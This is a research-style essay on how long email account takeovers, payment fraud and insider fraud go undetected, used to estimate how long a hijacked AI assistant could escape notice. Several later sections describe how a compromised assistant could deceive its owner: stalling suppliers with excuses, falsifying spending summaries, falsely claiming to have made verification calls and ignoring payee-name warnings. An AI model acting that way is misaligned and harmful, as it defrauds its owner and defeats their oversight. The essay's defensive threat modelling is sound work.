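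Shah and colleagues themselves studied work accounts, and their results were different. They started with 989 Microsoft 365 accounts that Barracuda, a security company, had flagged as compromised between August 2019 and January 2020 and that the employers had confirmed. Because six organisations accounted for most of the usable cases, they cut the set to 159 accounts at 111 organisations. They attributed a login to the intruder if it came from a country the employee hadn't logged in from during an earlier baseline month, or from a new state or province on a new kind of device.

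The time between the intruder's first and last login was at least a day in 51% of the accounts and at least a week in 37%. The median is roughly one day, but few intrusions lasted close to that long. Most lasted less than a day or at least a week, and only about 14% fell in between.

These durations are lower bounds, and the method is especially likely to cut the longest intrusions short. Shah and colleagues examined a two-month window around the first confirmed alert and assumed that the intruder had been absent in the month before it. If an intruder was already reading the mail in that baseline month, the method would have treated this activity as part of the employee's normal pattern. The rules also failed to detect intruders who logged in from the expected state. Shah and colleagues checked by hand ten accounts where the rules had found nothing, and they found signs of such intruders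 in six.

Intruders in work accounts also behaved more discreetly than the thieves Google had studied in 2011. Only two of the 159 accounts showed a password change during the attack, and none showed the intruder connecting a new application. Shah and colleagues suggest that intruders avoided both because either could alert the employee. Most intruders (78%) used only email, although the same login would often have opened shared files too.

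### How a payment fraud unfolds

Access to an email account is enough to commit business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this crime and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger reported losses. Account takeover, which the FBI counts separately, accounted for about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. These totals cover only what victims reported and don't show how long intruders had access, so that information has to come from individual cases and from the firms that clean up after break-ins.

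Invoice fraud through a hijacked email account usually begins with a stolen session. An employee clicks a link to the attacker's page, which passes everything they type to the real Microsoft sign-in page. Microsoft asks for a second factor, the employee approves it on their phone, and the attacker copies the token that keeps the browser logged in. Eye Security's *Identity, at AI Speed* (2026) reports that a second factor was in place and working in 79% of the cases the firm investigated in 2025. The attacker then reads the employee's email to learn who approves payments, how they write to each other and which invoices are due. The attacker waits for a suitable invoice, changes the bank details and hides any message that could expose the change.

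*Business Email Compromise*, Chris Kobbe's 2024 guest diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a case in which all of this happened in four days. The victim worked in an accounting department.

- 20 May 2024: after one attempt with an expired session and three failures at the second factor, the attacker logs in with the employee's valid password.
- 22 May: the attacker returns and looks around for about 34 minutes, probably finding an unpaid invoice from a supplier.
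- 23 May: the attacker creates inbox rules that move any message containing the supplier's name into the RSS Feeds folder, where few people ever look. Another company had bought the supplier, which wrote under both names, so there was a rule for each. The attacker puts a different bank account on the invoice and sends it to the next person in the approval chain. Despite its spelling and grammar mistakes, the accounting department approves and pays it.
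- Early that evening: the organisation's outside IT provider, alerted by the unusual inbox rule, secures the account.

By the earlier definitions, the dwell time was three days, and containment followed within hours of the first harmful act. Containment was fast but still too late to stop the payment, and the attacker withdrew the money shortly after it arrived.

Hiding the supplier's messages also triggered the alert. If the attacker had risked leaving them in the inbox, the provider might have seen nothing unusual that day, and the fraud would probably have lasted until the supplier asked for its money.

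The town of Arlington, Massachusetts, took much longer to find out. In September 2023 its employees were emailing a contractor on a new high school about payment problems. According to a memo from the town manager, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Town of Arlington loses $445,945 in wire fraud from cyberattack*, intruders were already reading the emails in some employees' accounts. They wrote to the town from an address that resembled the contractor's and asked it to pay by electronic transfer instead of by cheque. The request looked routine because towns often pay electronically. The intruders also fabricated emails from the employees' accounts, deleted them afterwards, and set up inbox rules to hide incoming messages.

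The town then made four monthly payments to the thieves, from October to January, according to StateScoop's *Massachusetts town loses $445,000 in email scam*. In February the real contractor asked where its money was. "It was immediately apparent that we had been defrauded", the town manager said in Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts Town Loses $446,000 in Cyber Attack* (2024).

Investigators found intruder activity from 12 September 2023 to 30 January 2024, a span of 140 days. If the town detected the intrusion when the contractor got in touch in February, the dwell time was between 142 and 170 days, depending on the date. The intruders had apparently stopped before anyone noticed them. During those months they also tried and failed to divert about $5 million in other payments, but none of these attempts seems to have led the town to the compromised accounts. An intrusion this long would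 not have fitted into the two-month window that Shah and colleagues used.

A fraud can also go unnoticed for weeks without anyone's mailbox being hijacked. Surfside Beach in South Carolina lost $545,000 after a similar request to switch from cheque to electronic payment. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that the scammers registered two lookalike addresses, one for the town and one for its contractor, and passed messages between them. Neither side noticed for 45 days. The two had a real business relationship, and each was getting plausible answers.

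### What incident responders have measured

Eye Security handled 279 cases of business email compromise in 2025, at mid-sized organisations in Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It reports a median dwell time of 19 minutes where the victim had continuous monitoring and 18 days where it didn't. For 2023 to 2025 as a whole, the figures were 23.8 minutes and 24.5 days.

Eye Security sells monitoring, and its 18-day figure for organisations without monitoring rests on only 22 of the 279 cases. The two groups also differ in how their cases were discovered. Monitoring catches intruders minutes after they log in, including some who would have looked at the mailbox and left without stealing anything. Eye Security says unmonitored organisations usually discover an intrusion when somebody notices a suspicious payment request, often after the money has gone. Intrusions that never led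 to such a request wouldn't be among the 22. Some of the gap therefore comes from which cases were counted, but it is hard to believe that all of it does, because 18 days is more than a thousand times as long as 19 minutes.

Of the two figures, the one for unmonitored cases is probably closer to what we would see with a hijacked assistant. Eye Security advises watching for odd session tokens, impossible travel between logins, new mailbox rules, unusual forwarding and applications that nobody asked to connect. A hijacked assistant needn't produce any of these signs. Detection would then depend on someone noticing that a payment looks wrong, which is how the unmonitored cases came to light.

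### Why some last hours and others months

The attacker's goal explains part of the split. The attacker in Kobbe's case needed one payment. Once it arrived, staying in the mailbox added risk for no gain unless there was another invoice worth stealing. The mugging story is nearly as quick. Bursztein and colleagues point out that it takes at least two rounds of email, one to ask for help and one to explain how to send the money, so even a short scam may take a day or two.

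The Arlington thieves were collecting a monthly payment, so each month they stayed hidden was worth roughly another $110,000, and they had other payments to try for. Spies have even less reason to leave, because new mail worth reading keeps arriving. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, describes the same difference in its 2025 cases, with criminal groups aiming for immediate impact and espionage groups and insiders trying to keep their access.

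The attacker's plans only partly explain how long an intrusion lasts. A short one may have ended because the thief got the money and left, or because somebody locked the thief out. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their under-a-day cases could have ended because the organisation responded quickly. A table of durations doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, which are very different for the victim.

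Resale may account for some of the longer cases. In 50 of the 159 work accounts, Shah and colleagues found that the intruder's activity stopped for at least a day, then resumed with logins from largely different places and internet providers. They suggest that one group had broken in and sold the password to another. In 30 of those accounts, the second group used Microsoft's applications more heavily than the first. Such gaps may be getting rarer, at least in the larger break-ins Mandiant investigates. The median time between one group gaining entry to those systems and a second group having access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups now arrange the handover in advance.

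Many takeovers are also short because people have to do the work by hand. Bursztein and colleagues watched five thieves at work for a while and found that they kept something like office hours, with a shared lunch break and little activity at weekends. A daily timetable divided their time between new victims and scams already under way. For people working like this, watching one mailbox for months until the right invoice turns up takes many hours, so it makes sense only if the expected payment is large.

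An intruder who hijacks an assistant needs to spend little time on each account, because the assistant already reads the mail every day. A planted note can lie dormant until the right message arrives, as in the Trojan Hippo attack. An outsider could leave such notes in a thousand assistants and wait, so accounts that a thief working by hand would have abandoned after three minutes might stay compromised for months.

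## How long do trusted insiders get away with fraud?

Dishonest employees stay hidden for months, and usually for longer than outsiders. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

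ACFE counts from the start of the fraud, which would give six days instead of 15 in the purchasing example. Cases involving employees rarely have an earlier date to count from, because nobody can tell when a previously honest employee began to think about stealing.

### A year in the typical case

Employers caught a third of the frauds within six months and 56% within a year, but 22% lasted more than two years, including 5% that lasted more than five. These durations are probably rough. More frauds were recorded as lasting 19 to 24 months (13%) than 13 to 18 months (9%), as you would expect if many investigators rounded to "two years".

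The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition. It fell to 12 by 2022 and has stayed there.

Some kinds of fraud last much longer than others. False financial statements ran for a median of 24 months, inflated or invented expense claims for 18, and billing fraud for 14. Cheque tampering and payroll fraud both ran for 13 months, and theft of cash kept on the premises for nine. Billing fraud is the closest match for the purchasing example, since it includes employees who buy things for themselves on the company's account. It featured in 28% of cases at small firms and 18% at organisations with 100 or more staff.

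Expense fraud probably lasts because the sums are small, at about $1,900 a month. Small sums can't explain why false accounts lasted longest of all, since those cost about $41,700 a month. Seniority is a more likely reason, because senior fraudsters may have nobody above them who checks. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23, even though owners and executives took more than three times as much per month as ordinary employees.

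ACFE puts the loss across all cases at $9,400 for each month a fraud continues. It must have calculated this differently from its monthly figures for each kind of fraud, which are the median loss divided by the median duration, because the same division for all cases ($104,000 over 12 months) gives about $8,700. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that lasted over five years. For the groups between seven months and four years, dividing the median loss by the midpoint of the duration range gives $7,800 to $10,500 a month. Early discovery therefore seems to save money roughly in proportion to the time it saves, although the groups contain different frauds by different people, and an individual fraud may not follow the pattern.

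### Who finds it, and how late

Most frauds are discovered because someone says something or looks at the books. The table gives the share of cases detected by each method and the median time those frauds had been running before detection.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
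| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Notification by the police | 2% | 24 |

The fast methods found few of the frauds. Surveillance, automated monitoring and reconciliation together account for about one case in ten.

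Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. (Another 14% were anonymous, and the categories overlap a little.) Out of every 100 frauds, roughly 24 surfaced through a tip from an employee, nine through a customer and five through a vendor. Customers and vendors could still report a hijacked assistant, but in a household or a one-person firm it has no colleagues, so the largest single source of discovery in ACFE's data would be missing. Of the tips that came through formal channels, 34% arrived by email, and a hijacked assistant might well be the first to read such a message.

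ACFE concludes that active methods, where the organisation goes looking for fraud, can uncover it up to four times faster than passive ones. That figure compares the fastest active method (six months) with the slowest passive one (24 months). Management review is also an active method, but the frauds it found had been running for 12 months, the same as those found by accident.

The comparison with the police also confuses cause and effect. A fraud reaches the police only if the firm's own checks have missed it, so it is bound to have run for a long time before the police were involved. The groups at both ends are also small, with 34 surveillance cases and 32 police cases in ACFE's table of losses by method of detection.

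### How much credit the controls deserve

ACFE also compared organisations with and without particular safeguards. Frauds lasted a median of eight months in organisations that had surprise audits and 16 months in those that didn't. The medians were nine and 16 months for proactive data monitoring, 10 and 18 for management review, and eight and 12 for job rotation or mandatory holidays.

These figures probably don't show how many months a firm would save by adopting each safeguard. In the same table, a code of conduct cuts the duration from 18 months to 12, as large a reduction as the one for an internal audit department. A code might encourage a few more people to speak up, but it adds no checks on invoices. More likely, organisations with a written code tend to have many other safeguards too, and the reduction reflects all of them.

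The safeguards tend to occur together partly because larger organisations are more likely to have each of them. Among organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 16% carried out surprise audits, 17% monitored their data proactively and 24% had a hotline. Among larger ones, the shares were 52%, 58% and 85%. Industry probably matters as well. Banks and other financial firms accounted for 439 of the cases, and the median fraud in those cases lasted eight months. If banks are also more likely than, say, builders to carry out surprise audits, some of the difference between eight and 16 months associated with those audits is due to industry.

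A safeguard can also lower the median without shortening any fraud. Suppose an employee pads invoices for three months and then leaves. If the firm audits its books, it finds the fraud afterwards and reports a three-month case, which lowers its median. Without an audit, the firm never learns of the fraud, so the case is missing from its figures.

ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" quicker detection, and one of the 18 it studied showed no such association. The median duration was 12 months whether or not an organisation offered employee support programmes. A large bank could measure the effect of surprise audits by sending auditors to randomly chosen branches and comparing the results. Until then, it seems reasonable to believe that surprise audits help, because people find false entries by looking at the books, but not to believe that they halve the duration of fraud.

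### Prosecuted frauds at financial firms

The ACFE cases come from a survey of investigators. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a Carnegie Mellon University study, started with US Secret Service files and added court records, press reports and interviews with investigators. It examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly against banks and other financial firms. Nearly all the insider cases had ended in a conviction.

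In the 47 insider cases with a full set of dates, employees had worked for the firm for an average of more than five years before they started stealing. Firms took another 32 months on average to detect the fraud, then waited nearly five more months before going to the police, usually after dismissing the employee.

Thirty-two months is much longer than ACFE's 12, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 32 months is an average, which a few very long frauds can raise well above the median, and ACFE's figure is a median. The durations in ACFE's data imply an average of at least 17 months. Prosecuted cases also tend to be bigger, as Cummings and colleagues acknowledge, and bigger frauds tend to have lasted longer. Even for their own sample, 32 months may be too high. They report averages of 33 months for managers and 18 for everyone else, and the two groups were almost equal in number,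 which points to about 26 months overall.

Their first finding is that criminals who went "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The half of the cases that lasted 32 months or more cost an average of $479,000, against about $383,000 for the shorter half. The longer frauds did only 25% more damage despite taking far more time, so the thieves took less each month. These longer frauds were made up of many small thefts. Every one with a known count involved at least 18, and the most persistent insider committed 756 in 47 months.

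This doesn't quite match ACFE's data, in which the monthly loss stays roughly level up to four years and then rises. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that their figures show no definitive link between duration and damage, and 47 cases are too few to settle the matter. Their explanation is still plausible, because staff who know that transfers above $10,000 need a manager's approval can avoid it by keeping each transfer below that amount.

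### IT workers with false identities

Most insiders in these studies were honest when they were hired, but North Korean IT workers deceive their employers from the first day. They take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and earn money for the North Korean government. The 122-day median from Mandiant's investigations covers these workers, and Kutscher reports that several of them lasted more than a year.

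These workers often depend on "laptop farms", homes in the United States where an accomplice keeps the employers' laptops running so that the worker appears to be in the country. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) describes raids on more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026, where law enforcement seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors separately charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies.

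There seems to be no official figure for how long a typical job of this kind lasts. The prosecutors' numbers average about $43,000 per company. If the salary was $100,000 a year, one worker would have earned that in around five months, which is close to Mandiant's figure of four months. This is a rough guess and could easily be wrong, since some companies may have hired more than one worker and the pay may have been higher or lower.

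The whole scheme has been running for about eight years, according to Greig, so companies have had plenty of time to learn about it. One reason it is hard to detect is that the work gets done. CyberScoop describes several people sharing one job and calling on outside experts, so the employer sees what looks like one exceptionally productive employee. No money goes missing either, because the employer is paying an agreed salary for work it receives.

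The worker's own behavior often exposes the fraud eventually. Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* says that teammates begin to question the quality of the work after weeks or months. The worker may struggle with technologies listed on their résumé or have trouble communicating. DTEX, a security firm quoted by CyberScoop, also found login records of sessions that ran for four or five days without a break, which no single person could sustain.

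A hijacked assistant needn't show either weakness. It was good at the job before the hijack and can remain good at it, because the same model is doing the work. Running for five days without logging out is also normal for an assistant. I therefore expect the North Korean cases to be easier to spot than a careful hijack, even though the employers had never met the people they hired.

### Managing another person's money

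Someone who looks after an older relative's finances may be the closest human counterpart to an AI assistant. Both pay the bills, open the statements and answer the bank's questions in someone else's name and with their permission. Neither of the two fraud studies covers people who abuse this role, because both count only frauds against organisations. Cummings and colleagues describe the nearest case, which comes from an accounting firm.

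An accountant there had done so well that her supervisor put her in sole charge of the books of two clients, one of which was the supervisor's own staffing agency. She added an invented employee to the agency's payroll and collected the wages, and several times she wrote fraudulent cheques to herself. Over six years she took more than $100,000, or about $1,400 a month. The fraud ended when the supervisor was preparing to buy a house and noticed a large amount of cash missing from one of the agency's accounts.

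The supervisor could have checked that account on any day in those six years. An older person who has handed over their finances because of failing eyesight or memory may not be able to check, and might never have a reason like the house purchase to do so. Such abuse could plausibly last until somebody else takes over the accounts or the money runs out. The owner of an AI assistant is able to check, but much of the assistant's purpose is to save them from having to, as the accountant did for the supervisor.

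### Why insiders are slow to catch

In 57 of the 80 fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, the insider used access the organisation had granted or got round a procedure by non-technical means. An employee who sends a fraudulent wire transfer typically uses the same screen as for an honest one, so the system records an ordinary transfer by an authorised person. Where the method of detection was known, audits found 41% of the frauds and fraud-monitoring software helped to detect only 6%. None of the employees who uncovered a fraud worked in IT. Software may have done better than these figures suggest, because a fraud that it blocked at the first attempt would probably never have become a Secret Service case.

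Insiders also know the firm's checks, so they can keep a payment under the approval limit or use a supplier whose invoices nobody queries. The average insider in the Carnegie Mellon cases had spent over five years earning the firm's trust, whereas a hijacker takes over whatever trust the owner has placed in the assistant.

Control of the records seems to matter most to how long a fraud lasts. Accountants evaded detection for an average of 41 months, and customer service staff for 10. Customer service staff did more damage per month, about $18,400 against $11,600, which may be part of the reason they were caught sooner. Cummings and colleagues point out that accountants were often both the first and the last line of defence for proper bookkeeping. There were only six accountants and 14 customer service staff, so the exact ratio means little. But it makes sense that accountants lasted longer,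 because a fraudulent payment looks wrong only when compared with records that the accountants themselves write.

Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of ACFE's cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Only 11% of cases involved no attempt at concealment. More than one insider in the Carnegie Mellon study altered customers' bank statements and then delivered them by hand. One of them, a manager, presented the hand delivery as good customer service. Similarly, a hijacked assistant asked to summarise the month's spending could give its owner a false summary that hides the fraud.

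Removing evidence of a fraud can expose it. A loan processor who had fraudulently increased her own loans removed the paperwork, and a routine audit caught her because it was missing. ACFE's figures on compulsory holidays suggest that some frauds also need daily attention and are exposed when a stand-in takes over. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000.

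People outside the organisation sometimes notice the loss first, but it can take several complaints to get a response. In another of the Carnegie Mellon cases, a temporary bank employee processed large cash deposits and put them in the vault. Over three months, the employee swapped 12 deposit bags for fakes and kept more than $92,000. The bank didn't begin to investigate until all 12 customers had complained that their money hadn't reached their accounts.

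## When do the people on the other end notice?

The customers in the deposit-bag case noticed the theft before the bank did because each of them knew how much money should have arrived. The people a hijacked assistant deals with can be in the same position. They can't see its memory or logs, but they know what the owner owes them, has promised them and has told them in person.

How soon the people on the other end notice depends on the evidence they have. An odd request can raise doubts as soon as it arrives, but they won't notice a missed payment until after the due date, or a broken promise until the promised day. Some contradictions come to light only when two people next meet. Suppose the owner tells a supplier over lunch that she will renew their contract, and on Thursday the assistant emails to cancel it. The email contradicts what she said, so the supplier has good reason to call her.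 The assistant may not know about the contradiction, because it has read all her mail but wasn't at the lunch.

### How often contacts raise the alarm

In 2011 the internet security company Commtouch polled people who had lost control of a Gmail, Yahoo, Hotmail or Facebook account. According to Dark Reading's *Users Whose Accounts Get Hacked Find Out From Their Friends* (2011), 54% had heard about it from friends, 31% had worked it out themselves and 15% had heard from the provider. The press reports don't include the number of people polled or how Commtouch found them, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

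Thieves had used more than two thirds of these accounts to send spam and scams, so the friends had plenty to notice, but the owners often had much less. A Commtouch director explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Expecting providers to notify you when your email account is hacked?* that spammers delete the sent items afterwards, and 23% of the victims weren't sure what the thief had done with the account.

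A better-documented survey two years later gave a similar answer. In *My religious aunt asked why I was trying to sell her viagra*, Shay, Ion and colleagues questioned 294 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Eighty-nine said somebody had broken into their email or social media account. When asked how they found out, 45 of them said someone had told them about something suspicious, 27 had noticed activity that wasn't theirs, 26 had heard from the provider and 15 couldn't log in. One victim was pleased that friends cared enough to send a warning.

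Respondents could tick several answers, so the survey doesn't establish who noticed first. Three quarters of the whole sample were under 35. Anyone with more than one break-in described the most upsetting, which was probably more likely than average to involve embarrassing messages to friends. The survey also leaves out break-ins that the account owners never discovered. When Shay and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,501 web users the survey's opening question, whether anyone had ever broken into their accounts, 18.7% didn't know.

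The official US survey for 2021 seems to contradict the older finding of about half. Harrell and Thompson found that only 8.3% of people with a misused existing account learned of it from family or friends. But most of those victims had lost money from a card or bank account, which friends wouldn't see. The 8.3% comes to about 1.8 million people, and for about 3.9 million victims the only misused account was email or social media. Even if all 1.8 million belonged to that second group, they would make up just 46% of it. The older finding is therefore slightly above the maximum consistent with the official figures, and the true share in 2021 was probably lower.

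Players of online games mostly notice for themselves. Schneider, Kallenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Achievement Unlocked*, analysed public posts about crime on gaming platforms. Among the posts about scams, 214 mentioned that the victim had seen something odd, 90 mentioned a login notification and 82 mentioned a warning from another player. Players probably notice because these thieves want their virtual goods, and they see that the goods are missing when they next log in. Of 724 posts about stolen accounts, only 26 mentioned the thief then targeting other people.

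On social media, thieves still write to the victim's friends. TechNewsWorld's *Social Media Account Hijacking Jumps 1,000% in Last 12 Months* reports that this happened to 71% of victims in a 2022 poll by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a charity. The poll covered only 97 people, according to Security Magazine.

Contacts therefore seem to be good at noticing hijackers who write to them. None of these surveys measured how long contacts took to notice, so the delay has to be estimated by adding up its parts.

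### Forty days for one invoice

A counterparty's warning takes as long as three delays added together:

delay = time until the counterparty expects something + time until they complain + time until the complaint reaches the owner

Suppose a supplier sends the owner's firm an invoice payable in 30 days. On the day it arrives, the hijacked assistant replaces the supplier's bank details with a thief's. The supplier expects no money before day 30, then allows ten days' grace and sends a reminder on day 40. If the owner reads the reminder that day and understands what it means, the swap has gone unnoticed for 40 days.

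The 40 days start at the first harmful act. If the planted note had already been in memory for nine days by then, as in the purchasing example, the dwell time would be 49 days.

The money would probably be gone by the time the supplier's reminder arrived. Even if the assistant waited until the due date to pay, the thief would have had the money for ten days by then. According to WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026), the FBI puts the success rate for recovering funds at 75% when victims discover the fraud within three days, but few suppliers chase an invoice that quickly.

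A single missing payment can realistically go unnoticed for 40 days. The Surfside Beach fraud went unnoticed for 45. Port City Daily (2026) reports that Carolina Beach, North Carolina, learned of a $200,000 theft in December 2025 when someone told town staff that an expected payment hadn't arrived. Arlington made four monthly payments to thieves before it heard from its contractor. The contractor may have been patient, or the thieves' mail-hiding rules may have caught an earlier complaint, but the public accounts don't include enough detail to tell.

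### When the assistant answers the reminder

The 40-day figure depends on the reminder reaching the owner. If the assistant handles the mail, it reads the reminder first. It can apologise and promise to pay in the next payment run in two weeks, and most suppliers would accept that at least once.

Suppose each excuse gains 14 days, the supplier believes each one with probability q, and it phones the owner the first time it doesn't. The average number of successful excuses is q/(1 − q), so the average delay is

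40 + 14 × q/(1 − q) days

The owner finds out after 54 days on average when q is 0.5, and after 96 days when q is 0.8. A real supplier would presumably get more suspicious with each excuse, which makes a very long series of excuses unlikely. But some suppliers have never spoken to the owner and would just keep emailing.

Human hijackers already write back to reassure recipients, though not often. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined 154 hijacked work accounts that had sent phishing emails, many of them to colleagues. Of these accounts, 107 received at least one reply from a recipient. In 27 of those cases, the hijacker responded with a reassurance, such as "Yes I sent it to you". Thirty hijackers also hid evidence by deleting phishing emails or replies within 30 seconds.

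Three quarters of the hijackers who received replies sent no reassurance, probably because most had written to more than 100 people and would have had to answer each doubter by hand. An assistant already answers email all day, so a hijacked one would probably reassure nearly everybody. The comparison is imperfect because those recipients were asking about a suspicious link, and a supplier who is owed $50,000 will press harder than a colleague wondering whether to open a document.

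A complaint reaches the owner sooner if the person making it can use a channel that the assistant can't read or alter. A spouse or business partner can do this easily. A foreign supplier who knows the firm only by email may have to look up a phone number, and may feel awkward calling.

Suppose each unhappy counterparty has a 10% chance of reaching the owner through an independent channel within a month, and that they act separately. With ten unhappy counterparties, the owner has a 65% chance of hearing from at least one within the month. With 20, the chance is 88%. A hijacker who cheats many people at once therefore runs a large risk of discovery, even if the assistant answers every email perfectly. The phishers in the 2019 study seem to have understood part of this, since they often put recipients in blind copy or wrote to them individually, which made it harder for the recipients to warn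 one another.

### What nobody will report

Many harmful acts give no one on the other end a reason to complain. If the assistant copies the owner's files to an outsider, the outsider is the only other party. The same is true when the Trojan Hippo attack collects private details.

Biased recommendations are nearly as safe for the hijacker. If the assistant always steers its owner towards one insurer, that insurer gains a customer and the others never learn that they lost one. The owner gets a policy that works, but pays perhaps 10% too much for it.

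A hijacked assistant's refusals are hard to spot. If it politely turns down a job offer or a rival supplier's bid, the other side sees an ordinary rejection, and people rarely call to check that a rejection was genuine.

A hijacker can steal money without leaving anyone unpaid. If the assistant pays both the thief and the supplier, the supplier has no reason to write on day 40, and the theft appears only in the owner's accounts, as an extra payment. This costs the hijacker nothing, since the owner's money covers both payments, and it would invalidate every calculation in the last two parts. It works only if the account holds enough money and the owner doesn't compare payments with invoices.

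### Does it sound like the owner?

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Alert* (2026) tells staff who handle payments to check the sender's address and watch for unexpected changes in tone. Watching for changes in tone makes sense when a stranger is writing in the owner's name. A stiff request for a bank transfer would seem odd from an old friend who always signs off with a joke.

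An unfamiliar writing style gives recipients limited protection, even against human thieves. The accounting department in Kobbe's case paid an invoice despite its spelling and grammar mistakes. The phishers in the 2019 study barely tried to sound like anyone. Only 7% of their campaigns used content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and all 180 campaigns combined drew on 444 common English words. At least 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts still led to the capture of another. Most recipients didn't fall for it, though, and the typical successful hijacker captured one account for every 542 colleagues contacted. Some recipients may have noticed the bland wording, while others may have distrusted the link or never opened the email. The data can't separate these groups.

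Odd wording becomes a much weaker clue still when an assistant normally writes the owner's mail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipient finds 2% of the messages an owner writes oddly worded, compared with 40% of those a thief writes. Odd wording then multiplies the odds of fraud by 20. If one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, an oddly worded one has about a 2% chance of being fraudulent, which is low but perhaps enough to justify a phone call about a large payment. If the same assistant writes both the genuine and the fraudulent messages, recipients will find about the same share of each odd, so the multiplier falls to one and the wording no longer helps them detect fraud.

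Research on whether people can recognise AI-written text doesn't show whether they would notice a hijacked assistant. Even a recipient who always recognised AI-written text couldn't use that skill to pick out the fraudulent message, because the assistant wrote last week's honest one too. A useful study would test whether recipients can tell a hijacked assistant's messages from those it sent before the hijack. They probably can't by style alone, unless the attacker dictates the words.

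People may also learn to ignore changes in the owner's writing after the owner starts using an assistant. When the owner's emails suddenly become longer and more polite, friends ask about it and learn that "it's just the assistant". They may then explain the next change the same way, even if a hijacker caused it.

The content of a message remains a more reliable clue than its style. A supplier can still notice that a message contradicts what the owner said at lunch, or that the owner seems to have forgotten something they both know. But such mistakes become less likely as owners give their assistants more to read, because the hijacker can read it too, including any notes the assistant took at the lunch.

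### When the other side has an assistant as well

A supplier's own assistant could shorten the first part of the process. It can match payments against invoices every night and send a reminder on day 31, when a person would often wait until day 40 out of embarrassment. It can also compare every new set of bank details with the old ones, a check people tend to skip when they are busy.

The trouble starts when the hijacked assistant replies within seconds that payment is on its way. The supplier's assistant then records a new expected date, and nobody at either firm has read the messages.

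A friend's assistant could remove useful information too. If it condenses a strange, pleading email into "Anna asks to borrow $800 until Friday", the friend never sees the wording that would have seemed wrong. The hijack might also spread if a message with hidden instructions takes over the supplier's assistant, and the reminders would then stop.

A supplier could keep the excuses from going on indefinitely by requiring a person to phone the owner once an invoice is 15 days overdue. The owner would then find out on day 45, however convincing the emails were. The call matters more than the faster reminders, but a supplier that automates its reminders may be tempted to stop phoning.

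### Checking outside the mailbox

A call-back can catch fraud before a payment is missed. When an email asks for a change of bank details, the payer phones a known contact before sending any money. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General stresses that the number must come from earlier dealings, not from the request, since a thief would supply their own number.

If the hijacked assistant tells the owner's customers that the firm has changed banks, a single customer who calls the owner to confirm the change can expose the hijack that day. Otherwise, customers pay the thief on time and think their bills are settled. The owner then has to notice the missing income, but may be relying on the assistant to track it.

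A call-back does little good if the payment goes ahead when nobody answers, as happened in Surfside Beach. The request for an electronic transfer arrived 90 minutes after a genuine exchange about the timing of the cheque. WFAE reports that the town tried to reach the contractor's chief executive to confirm the change, but never did, and made the transfer a few days later anyway. A rule that holds the payment until somebody answers would have stopped it.

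Baltimore had no such rule. In December 2024, a fraudster registered as a contact for one of the city's suppliers, using a real employee's name and a personal email address, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. City staff later accepted fake voided cheques as proof of a new bank account. The city sent about $803,000 on 21 February and $721,000 on 10 March. When the fraudster's bank called the city's bank about suspicious activity on 13 March, the supplier still did not know that anyone had changed its details.

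The bank called 20 days after the first payment and three days after the second. The city recovered the amount of the second payment and lost the amount of the first. One case proves little, but this one closely fits the FBI's three-day figure.

Baltimore now requires a phone call for every change of bank details and waits 48 hours before a change takes effect. It also planned to email suppliers automatically before any change to their profiles, according to Baltimore Brew's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025). Those emails help only if they go to an address the fraudster didn't provide. Even the correct address isn't enough if an outsider has hijacked the supplier's assistant, because the assistant can read the warning and file it away.

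The city was also discussing tools to validate bank accounts. One common tool is a payee-name check, where the bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account before the money moves. This would be a better test than a picture of a voided cheque, which anyone can forge. It takes seconds and doesn't require a phone call. A thief can get round it by opening an account in a similar name, or by explaining in advance that the payment will go to a parent company.

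Both checks can fail if the hijacked assistant carries them out. An honest customer who sees a warning that the names don't match will probably stop and ask. But if the owner's hijacked assistant is making the payment, it receives the warning and can ignore it. An assistant told to phone the supplier before changing the supplier's bank details can also claim to have called without doing so. For payments out of the owner's account, somebody other than the assistant has to make the call or receive the warning.

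It's hard to say how many frauds these checks prevent, because a fraud stopped by a phone call rarely makes the news. In most reported cases, the check failed or nobody made it.

The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Personally VERIFY vendor invoices and change requests before processing* warns state employees not to rely solely on texts, emails or calls, since criminals can clone and spoof them. Dialling a known number is safer than trusting an incoming call, but this check depends on a person answering. If the owner lets the assistant take incoming calls, a customer could dial the right number to check new bank details, and the hijacked assistant could confirm that they are genuine.

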